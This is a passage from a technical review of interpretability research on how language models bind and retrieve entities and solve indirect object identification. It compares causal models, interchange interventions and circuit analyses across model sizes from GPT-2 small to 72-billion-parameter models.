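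These numbers could also support Feng and Steinhardt. If recall barely improves between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, better recall can't explain a rise in the intervention's effect over that range. But the threshold is a coarse measure. When Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted smooth recall curves for 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity rose roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82. They also point out that recall can't show where a failure occurs. A network that retains 80% of the pairings and always retrieves them makes as many errors as one that retains them all and retrieves 80%, and only interventions could distinguish the two.

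Mixing model families also complicates the comparison. The Pythia models share their training data, but the LLaMA models may not, since Touvron, Lavril and colleagues set out in *LLaMA* to build state-of-the-art models from public data, not a controlled series. Without the 65B version, LLaMA also contributes at most three sizes. A trend from small Pythia models to large LLaMA ones mixes the effect of size with every other difference between the families, and those differences can matter a great deal. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24 pairs, while the Pythia model with four times as many parameters reached 4.

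The evidence against degradation is stronger. If large models had switched to another way of binding, they would still answer well, but changing their tags would have little effect. In LLaMA-30B, changing the tags reverses nearly every answer. So the binding-ID model still fits at 30 billion parameters, and at 65 billion on the harder task. It is still unclear whether it fits better than in smaller models. Reporting the corrected score for every model would do much to settle this, as would giving each model as many pairs as it can handle at the same accuracy across models.

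### A format that needs another causal model

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where binding IDs fail. It is a multiple-choice question about whether a film review is positive or negative, with the options listed before the review:

- text 1: "C: Negative", then "A: Positive"
- text 2: "A: Negative", then "C: Positive"

The network has to bind each letter to its option. Under the binding-ID hypothesis, the activations at "Negative" contain the option and tag 0, which are the same in both texts, so copying the activations at the options from text 2 into text 1 should change nothing. But copying only those at the last part of each option ("ative" and the blank after it) switched the network's letters almost completely. Those activations must therefore contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

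A test for binding IDs alone would show a poor fit on this format, even though the network has an equally simple mechanism, direct binding. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this format, so the experiment used Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Either the format or the fine-tuning may have led to direct binding. Because the experiment used only one model, it also can't show whether the mechanism depends on model size.

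### Tags as places in a list

In the capitals task, the first pair always has tag 0 and the second has tag 1, so a tag could just record the order of the pairs. Position independence doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the network doesn't use word positions when it answers. The network could have counted the pairs earlier and stored the count in its activations.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence for such a count. Each text described seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked what one of the boxes contains. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations at the box's name in the question varied most. In the middle layers, one of these directions sorted the boxes by order of mention. Moving the activation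 for Box Z one step along it changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". But sometimes another step skipped an object or left the answer unchanged.

Two further tests indicate that the direction mainly encodes order. Adding filler words at the start moves every box to a later position without changing the order, and this had almost no effect on where the boxes fell along the direction. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes were no longer related, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The objects and boxes still lined up along the direction nearly as well as before. The direction can serve for binding because related things usually appear in the same order. In the causal model, the tag can therefore be described more specifically as a place in a list, which fits the finding that tags close to each other are easy to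 confuse.

Dai and colleagues found the ordering direction in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to one model family, but all five models are about the same size. Effect sizes aren't comparable between the models because the team chose the layer and the strength of the push separately for each one. They report an effect about twice as large in Float-7B as in Llama2-7B and suggest that fine-tuning may have enhanced the mechanism. But they multiplied the push by 5.0 in Float-7B and only 3.0 in Llama2-7B, which might account for much of the difference.

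A list of places is not enough when each entity has several attributes, such as a person's city of birth and current city. For this case, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a grid in the models' activations, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. They moved the activation at a city's name around this grid and measured how strongly the model favored that city as the answer. This preference was strongest in the cell for the right person and relation and fell off smoothly around it. Pushing activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect. Both models in the study, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, are again the same size.

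Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) applied this line of work in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, where they read whole statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from a network's activations. The most useful follow-up for evidence on size is *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and finds that order is only one of three kinds of information the models use to retrieve a bound entity.

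## Retrieving bound entities in nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters

The tests of binding IDs used two or three pairs, few enough that a tag for the pair's position in the list predicted the answers well. *Mixing Mechanisms*, by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, extends the list to 20 groups of entities. At that length, position predicts less than half of the answers after a swap, and two other kinds of information explain much of the rest. The study covers nine models from three families, so it can also help show whether larger models retrieve entities differently.

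### Three kinds of retrieval

Suppose a text says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question is what Ann loves. Three simple causal models give the right answer, each with a single variable:

- Positional retrieval stores the place of the queried pair, here 2, and outputs the food in second place.
- Lexical retrieval stores the queried word, "Ann", and outputs the food that goes with it.
- Reflexive retrieval stores a pointer to the answer itself, "pie", and outputs that word if it occurs in the text.

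Reflexive retrieval is indirect because attention in these language models can't reach later words. If the question is "Who loves pie?", the answer "Ann" comes before "pie" in the text, so the activations at "Ann" can't contain information about the pie, and a lexical search for the person labelled "pie" would fail. However, the activations at "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can use to answer the question.

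Experiments that block attention support this account. When the answer came first in its group, Gur-Arieh and his co-authors stopped the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, they blocked attention from the queried word to every listed entity, and accuracy was still 90%.

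Lexical retrieval resembles direct storage of pairings, which Feng and Steinhardt had used swaps to rule out for two pairs in LLaMA-30B. Lexical retrieval appears in longer lists, though in different language models.

### A swap with four possible outcomes

On ordinary questions, the three causal models always agree. To separate them, the study uses pairs of inputs like these:

| Place | Base text | Source text |
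|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The answer to the base question is "tea". The source question is about Ann, who is in second place and loves pie. If the swap transfers the place, the network should output the second food in the base text, "jam". If it transfers the word "Ann", the network should look up Ann in the base text and output "ale". If it transfers a pointer to "pie", the network should output "pie". If the swap has no effect, the output should still be "tea".

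The swap replaces the whole residual stream vector at the last token, just before the network looks up the answer, without using a learned direction. The team chose the last layer before swaps begin to transfer a finished answer, rather than selecting a layer by its score.

The choice of layer matters because "pie" is also the source's answer. If the network had already found the answer by that layer, it would output "pie" after the swap even if reflexive retrieval didn't exist. The team therefore tried sources whose answer doesn't occur in the base text. With the swap at the chosen layer, the network didn't output the absent word and relied on position instead. With the swap one layer later, it did output the word. The vector at the chosen layer therefore seems to contain a pointer that the network still has to follow.

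### Where position fails

With 20 groups, position determines the answer almost completely when the swap points to the first or last group. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model in the study, position accounts for only about 20% of answers when the swap points to the middle of the list. Lexical and reflexive retrieval account for many of the rest. Reflexive retrieval is stronger when the question asks for the first item in a group, and lexical retrieval is stronger when it asks for the last.

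Some answers match none of the three predictions. These cluster around the place that positional retrieval would pick, so the network often seems to represent the position only roughly and miss by a few groups. Classifiers trained on the activations also confuse groups in the middle of the list, though they easily identify the first and last, and they do worse as the list grows.

The team varied the list from 3 to 20 groups in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Position worked for groups near the start and end of the list at every length, but it worked less well for the middle groups as the list grew. A longer list also means a longer text, so they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group text. The results barely changed, which suggests that the number of entities matters more than the number of words.

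None of this is visible in ordinary accuracy. In the conference slides *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stays above 98% as the list grows, while reliance on position drops. When position and one of the other mechanisms point to the same entity, Gemma-2-2B consistently gives that entity as its answer. All three mechanisms agree on an ordinary input, so the model can still answer correctly when position is weak.

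This limits what we can conclude from earlier results on entity binding. A list of two pairs has none in the middle, and a list of three has only one. Short lists therefore test position almost entirely at the ends, where it works best. Feng and Steinhardt compared model sizes on three pairs, so even a perfect score for their largest model would be little evidence of how it handles 20. To show that a causal model still applies to large models, a study has to vary the length of the input as well as the size of the network.

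### Combining the three

The next step was a single causal model with all three variables. *Arithmetic and question answering* studies use the same general method of combining causal models, but here the combination works through scores. Let p, l and r be the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval would pick. The score of the entity in group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex[l] · [i = l] + w_ref[r] · [i = r]

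N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on p, so groups near p also get some support. A bracket such as [i = l] is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, which means that the lexical and reflexive terms each support a single group. The width of the bell curve depends on the place:

σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. A softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, gives the predicted distribution over the listed entities. With 20 groups there are 44 numbers to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and the three numbers that set the width. In the fitted version for questions about the middle word of a group, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

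To fit these numbers, the team ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r and averaged the network's probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and 15% for the final test. They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", where the question can be about the person, the genre or the instrument.

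| Causal model | Person | Genre | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with the network's measured position curve | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with position as a single group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
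| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full causal model averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position as a single group and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Removing terms confirms that they matter for entities in different positions. Removing the lexical term hardly changes the score for the person, who comes first, but lowers it by 19 points for the instrument, which comes last. Removing the reflexive term lowers the score for the person but hardly changes it for the instrument.

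The gap between 0.44 and 0.95 makes position look worse than it is. A causal model that puts all its probability on one group scores low whenever the network spreads its probability over several. For example, if the network gives the predicted entity a probability of 20%, the similarity is about 0.39. Modeling position as a bell curve gives an average similarity of 0.76. So roughly three fifths of the improvement comes from letting position be imprecise, and the rest from adding the other two mechanisms.

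A similarity of 0.95 is also easier to reach than an IIA of 95%. The causal model predicts average probabilities over 150 swaps, so it can score well even when it can't predict the network's answer on a particular swap. The final test used new combinations of p, l and r, but each individual value had appeared during fitting. The test therefore shows that the three effects combine roughly as the formula predicts, but not that the fitted numbers would work for a list of 40.

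The team also fitted the combined causal model to Qwen2.5-7B. Across two tasks, the causal model scored 0.92 to 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 to 0.96 on Gemma-2-2B. Replacing the bell curve with the measured position curve raised scores by 0.03 to 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma-2-2B, so a bell curve describes positional retrieval slightly less well in Qwen2.5-7B. But the two networks come from different families, and there are no scores for the combined causal model on any larger network.

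### Filler text

Real texts rarely list 20 facts in a row, so the team put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. They then repeated the swaps on Gemma-2-2B, using the task of saying which box an object is in. The mixture stayed much the same as the text grew to ten times its original length.

With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened, while positional retrieval and near misses around the position became slightly more common. Positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost none of it was usable for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The team suggests that this could help explain why language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long texts. The test shows that the same mechanisms are at work in longer texts, but the team didn't refit the combined causal model, and the weights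 from short texts would probably be wrong there.

Varying the wording made less difference. When the phrasing of each fact was chosen at random from 12 options, both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern as before.

### The same mixture at every size

The nine models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The team tested all nine on two of their ten tasks, one about boxes and one about music. They ran the other eight tasks only on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

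In the plots for all nine models, retrieval by position dominates at both ends of the list. Lexical and reflexive retrieval take over in the middle, where some answers fall near the predicted position rather than on it. So a model with 72 billion parameters has the same weakness in the middle as one with 2 billion. In the Qwen family, however, the team noticed that retrieval by position becomes more effective with size.

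Enouen and Galhotra (2026) quantified this comparison in *Shifting Mechanisms*. They ran the same kind of swap on 22 models, including the original nine, using all ten tasks and every type of question. Each model received 29,000 swaps, all with 20 entities. They replaced the activations at four token positions near the end of the prompt instead of only the last. The table gives the percentage of swaps with each outcome. The last column is the positional share divided by the sum of the lexical and reflexive shares.

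| Model | Positional | Reflexive | Lexical | No effect | Another word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.2 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 2.2 | 31.1 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.1 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 1.9 | 25.4 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33.0 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 36.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37.9 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.27 |
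| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 8.0 | 27.4 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 1.05 |

All three mechanisms are present in every model, and position has the largest share in each. In all three families, the balance shifts towards position as models get larger, most clearly in Qwen2.5.

The positional share is the IIA of the causal model that uses position alone. It rises with size in every family, but even in the 72-billion-parameter model, this causal model predicts the wrong result for more than half of the swaps. Someone who tested only this causal model might conclude from the rise that larger models are easier to explain.

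### What changes in the balance

The shift may mean that larger models rely less on lexical and reflexive retrieval. It may also mean that they rely on position about as much as smaller models but locate the right group more precisely. The ratio leaves out near misses, so it would then rise as near misses became exact hits.

The Qwen2.5 figures mostly fit the second reading. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the positional share grows by 10 points and the share of other words shrinks by 11, while the lexical and reflexive shares together fall by only about 3. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the lexical and reflexive shares fall more, by 7 and 13 points between the smallest and largest models. Measuring the average distance between the network's answer and the predicted group at every size would help distinguish the two readings.

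Whether the three mechanisms together fit better or worse with size depends on the model family. The share of swaps that follow one of them rises from 61% to 71% in Qwen2.5, starts and ends at 67% in Gemma 2, and falls from 65% to 56% in Llama 3.1. Most of the fall in Llama comes from swaps that have no effect. Without those, the share falls from 70% to 66%.

Swaps without an effect are more common in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. Some of the information may reach the answer through other layers or token positions. If so, the causal model could still be right, but the swap would miss part of the information it is meant to replace.

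### Size or architecture?

Newer model families don't all shift towards position as they grow. In Qwen3, the ratio is 0.72, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.86 for models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, it falls from 0.48 to 0.38 to 0.34 between 4 and 27 billion parameters, because the reflexive share grows from 24% to 43%. The share of swaps that the three mechanisms together account for also rises with size in Gemma 3, from 70% to 83%. Gemma 4 has no clear trend.

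Enouen and Galhotra attribute much of the difference between families to how the models encode position. The nine original models use rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 encode position differently in layers that attend only to nearby words than in layers that attend to the whole text. Regardless of size, every model with uniform encoding had a ratio of at least 0.59, and every model with mixed encoding had a ratio of at most 0.53.

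They then tested this on networks with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. In one network, half of the layers attended only to nearby words, and every layer had position embeddings. Its ratio on the boxes task was 0.40. A second network differed only in having no position embeddings in the layers that attend to the whole text, and its ratio was 0.14. After further training on longer texts, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.13. The two networks' ratios thus differ by a factor of two to three, about as much as those of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. A classifier that predicts an entity's place in the list from a network's activations was also about 9 points less accurate on the second network at both stages of training, while its accuracy for the associated object stayed at about 99%. Networks that represent order less accurately apparently learn to rely more on the words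 themselves.

Within model families that encode position uniformly, larger models tend to use it more, but a change in architecture can cancel or reverse this trend.

More detailed studies of the mechanisms have covered only small models. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found small sets of directions for binding information in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. These directions are in the query and key vectors, which attention heads compare to compute attention weights. For the newest large models, behaviour provides only weak evidence about the mechanism. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that record the previous entity alongside the current one but can make only limited use of that record. Newer frontier models succeed at a task that this limitation should make harder, which might mean that they bind entities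 in a more sophisticated way.

The fixed list of 20 entities makes the effect of size harder to interpret, because the list may be harder for some models than for others. In the recall test by Ravulapalli and Chadha, performance fell below the halfway mark at 3 pairs in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, at 10 in the 1.5-billion model and at 16 in the 7-billion model. The 3-billion model reached the test's maximum of 24, so its limit may be higher. If position stays precise over longer lists in larger models, a large model with 20 entities might have the same mixture as a small one with 10. The apparent effect of size would then reflect how long the list is relative to what each model can handle. Repeating the sweep from 3 to 20 groups on the 27-, 70- and 72-billion-parameter models would test this.

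## Indirect object identification from GPT-2 small to larger models

The entity retrieval tests separated an entity's place in a list from the word itself. Both kinds of information also matter in indirect object identification (IOI), where a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour through GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

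Most work on IOI measures performance by the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a network gives a word before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

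### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that carry it out by using path patching, working backwards from the output. Path patching replaces one head's output with the output it produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The change can directly affect only a chosen target, such as the final prediction or the query vector that guides a later head's attention. If the logit difference drops, the connection between the head and the target matters.

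The resulting circuit has 26 heads.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | The name just before that word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | The same, found through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Which name to avoid |
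| Name-mover | 3 | Last word | A copy of the name it attends to |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Last word | A lower score for the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Last word | Mostly a copy of a name, if the name-movers are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

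The negative name-movers lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria, including faithfulness, which is whether the circuit can do the task without the network's other heads. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names, the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference.

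Faithfulness alone is a weak test because a circuit can be perfectly faithful even if it includes only one of two copies of a mechanism in the network. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the whole network still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when the team removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the network up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference.

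Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the logit difference, at least after some other heads are removed. All 26 heads did, though some changed it by only about 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. But the simpler circuit was much less complete when the team removed random sets of heads. The number of heads in a circuit therefore depends heavily on the criterion used to evaluate it, which matters for any claim that circuits grow with model size.

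### Position and identity

A causal model needs more than a list of heads. Removing a head shows that the network depends on it, but doesn't predict what the network will output if the head's signal takes a different value. Predicting that requires variables and a rule for computing the answer from their values.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name-movers away from a place ("not the second name") or from a word ("not John"). So the two variables are the position of the repeated name and its identity. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on other sentences. Suppose the base is the sentence about Mary and John above:

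- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" reverses the position but keeps the identity.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" keeps the position but reverses the identity.
- A sentence with two unrelated names can keep or reverse the position, while its identity signal points to neither Mary nor John.

The table gives the average logit difference after each swap. A negative number means that the network now prefers the wrong name.

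| Identity signal | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These are interchange interventions, although the score is an average logit difference instead of IIA. The results are close to

logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and identity is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. All six observed values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so a little information about the original names may reach the output without passing through these heads.

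Position determines which name wins on average in all six cases, and identity only changes the margin. A causal model with position alone would therefore predict the same winners. The IIA can't be inferred from these averages, because even at −0.99, a fair number of individual sentences may not have switched. A later benchmark scores how well search methods locate the two variables.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position in their output had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%. The signal also seems to encode relative position, since adding words at the start of the source sentence, which moves both occurrences of "John" equally, made no difference.

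The causal model applies only to sentences with one repeated name. Wang and colleagues also added a sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The causal model explains why errors increase, since detecting a repetition no longer singles out one name, but not how the network still gets the other 77% right.

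### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Some of the heads that directly influenced its output didn't attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) then repeated the path patching on 1,000 sentences that GPT-2 medium completed correctly.

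They found the same sequence of detecting the repetition, inhibiting attention to the repeated name and copying the other name. The heads were different, and the inhibition heads are in layers that GPT-2 small doesn't have.

The negative mover head also has a different effect in GPT-2 medium. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score, which helps the network instead of hindering it. It has the largest direct effect of any head. Its query depends mostly on different heads from those that guide the ordinary mover heads, which copy the right name. Two of its three main sources show no obvious attention pattern, so the suppression of the wrong name is only partly explained.

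Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to make a prediction about another task, Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the color of one of them. GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, the model also used 25 for IOI, but the inhibition heads didn't provide a useful signal on Colored Objects. The circuit for a year-comparison task shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit.

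If the account of IOI is right, making the inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colors should turn the mover heads away from them. This intervention raised accuracy to 81.5%, and making the negative mover head attend to the wrong colors too raised it to 93.7%. Some improvement was to be expected because the intervention gave the network information about which answers were wrong. The stronger evidence is that the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors, as predicted, although the intervention didn't change those heads directly. Comparing two lists of heads could not have tested this prediction.

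### Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Two sizes of GPT-2 can't establish a trend. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison with the Pythia models. All but the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, ended up about equally good at IOI, so differences in task accuracy largely don't complicate the comparison.

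The team classified heads by their behaviour and then measured how much of the total effect on each stage came from heads of the expected type:

- name-mover and copy-suppression heads, for the effect on the output
- S-inhibition heads, for the effect on the name-movers
- induction and duplicate-token heads, for the effect on the S-inhibition heads

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the output. They stayed high in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But where a share is just above 50%, heads that don't fit the description account for nearly half of the effect on that stage.

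S-inhibition heads also had to pass a test of the position variable: removing a head's position information while keeping its identity information had to lower the logit difference and shift the name-movers' attention from the right name to the wrong one. This is the closest the study came to testing the causal model itself. It suggests that position matters at every size tested, but doesn't measure how much it matters relative to identity.

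The types of head differed slightly with model size. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads help by lowering the score of the wrong name, as the negative mover does in GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues had speculated that a larger network might better separate suppression from copying. But the circuit in the smallest Pythia model studied, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, also includes copy-suppression heads, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

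Even within one network, the heads that perform a given role can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the network's performance didn't drop.

Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits had more components in larger models. For IOI, the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that retained at least 80% of the network's performance. Larger models seem to use more heads of the same types. The algorithm isn't necessarily spread across a larger share of the network, though, because larger models also have more heads in total. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 384, while the 160-million-parameter model has 144. The correlation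 also comes from only a handful of models.

### Newer model families

Counting the heads needed to break a behaviour gives different results from counting those needed to sustain it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads one at a time until the logit difference had fallen by 80%. This took 5, 2 and 3 heads in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, so IOI showed no sign of spreading across more heads as model size increased. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it took one head each.

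Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value vectors. But Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training data, so isolating the cause would require comparing networks that differ only in their attention mechanism.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the damage from removing the critical head may be general instead of specific to IOI. The head is in the very first layer, and removing a head there also destroys the models' recall of facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh's control removed heads from the middle layers, so it doesn't rule this out. Another reason for doubt is that the networks barely solved the task on these sentences. The Pythia models' logit differences were 0.29 to 0.55, or odds of less than 2 to 1 for the right name.

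Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that tracing circuits head by head hasn't generalized to larger models, and instead looks for small subspaces of the residual stream. The method picks directions along which the activations vary and to which the answer is sensitive. Schiffman applied it to six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

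In every network, two subspaces were enough, one at the repeated name and one in later layers at the last word. These locations match the route from the duplicate-token heads to the name-movers in GPT-2 small. The two subspaces together had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the network's width.

Schiffman tested the two subspaces on new sentences with new names and measured how well the networks' outputs separated the two possible answers, with 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 for complete reversal. Keeping only the information in the two subspaces left the score above 0.99. Removing both lowered it to between 0.53 and 0.69. Flipping the activations within either subspace lowered it to below 0.07, so the networks almost always gave the other name.

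The connection between the two subspaces is also similar across networks. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first subspace to the second on ordinary runs, then swapped the first subspace between sentences. The map predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second. On average, a network's own map predicted 77% of the change, and a map borrowed from another network predicted 60%. These results measure how well the map fits under intervention, and they cover much larger models than the earlier studies. The map describes how activations change, but its success doesn't identify the variables they represent.

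Schiffman's sentence pairs differ in which name is repeated, so the repeated name's position and identity always change together. A further test comes closer to separating the two. At the repeated name, Schiffman added both the average difference between the paired sentences, in which individual names should largely cancel out, and the difference between the two names. Adding both reversed the answer in all six models, but adding either one alone did not do so reliably.

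If the average difference represents position, position alone isn't enough to control the answer at this point in the network. But in GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, reversing position alone was enough on average. The results may differ because of where the interventions were made rather than model size, since GPT-2 small is one of Schiffman's six models.

### What "the same algorithm" means

In causal abstraction, the heads that carry a variable belong to the alignment between the network and the causal model, not to the causal model itself. Two networks therefore carry out the same algorithm if they have the same variables and swapping their values has the same effects, even if different heads carry the variables. Under this definition, extra name-mover heads in a larger network don't change the algorithm, and neither does the lack of duplicate-token heads in the smallest Pythia circuit,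 as long as induction heads supply the position.

A causal model that outputs only the predicted name can't distinguish a network that only copies "Mary" from one that also suppresses "John". A more detailed causal model could, and under it GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium would have different algorithms. So whether the algorithm stays the same as models grow depends partly on how detailed the causal model is.

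Only the experiment on GPT-2 small directly measured how well the two-variable causal model fits. The evidence from GPT-2 medium and Pythia mostly shows that they have similar types of head, connected in a similar order. The S-inhibition heads in a large model could rely mainly on identity, with position playing a minor part, and still pass the position test and produce shares as high as those Tigges and colleagues measured. Such a shift is plausible in IOI because retrieval of bound entities shifts between position and the words themselves in some model families.

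Repeating the six swaps from GPT-2 small at every Pythia size would directly measure the weights of the two variables. The swaps replace the output of whole heads, so they also avoid the risks of a flexible search, which Sutter and colleagues showed can find IOI variables even in untrained Pythia models.

Such a comparison would have to use the same sentences throughout, because a circuit can depend on their form. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identified IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from one form of sentence and tested them on others, such as passive sentences or sentences with three people. The circuits worked well on some forms but noticeably worse on others. Two studies that use different sentences may therefore find different circuits even in the same network.

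## Arithmetic and question answering under fixed causal models

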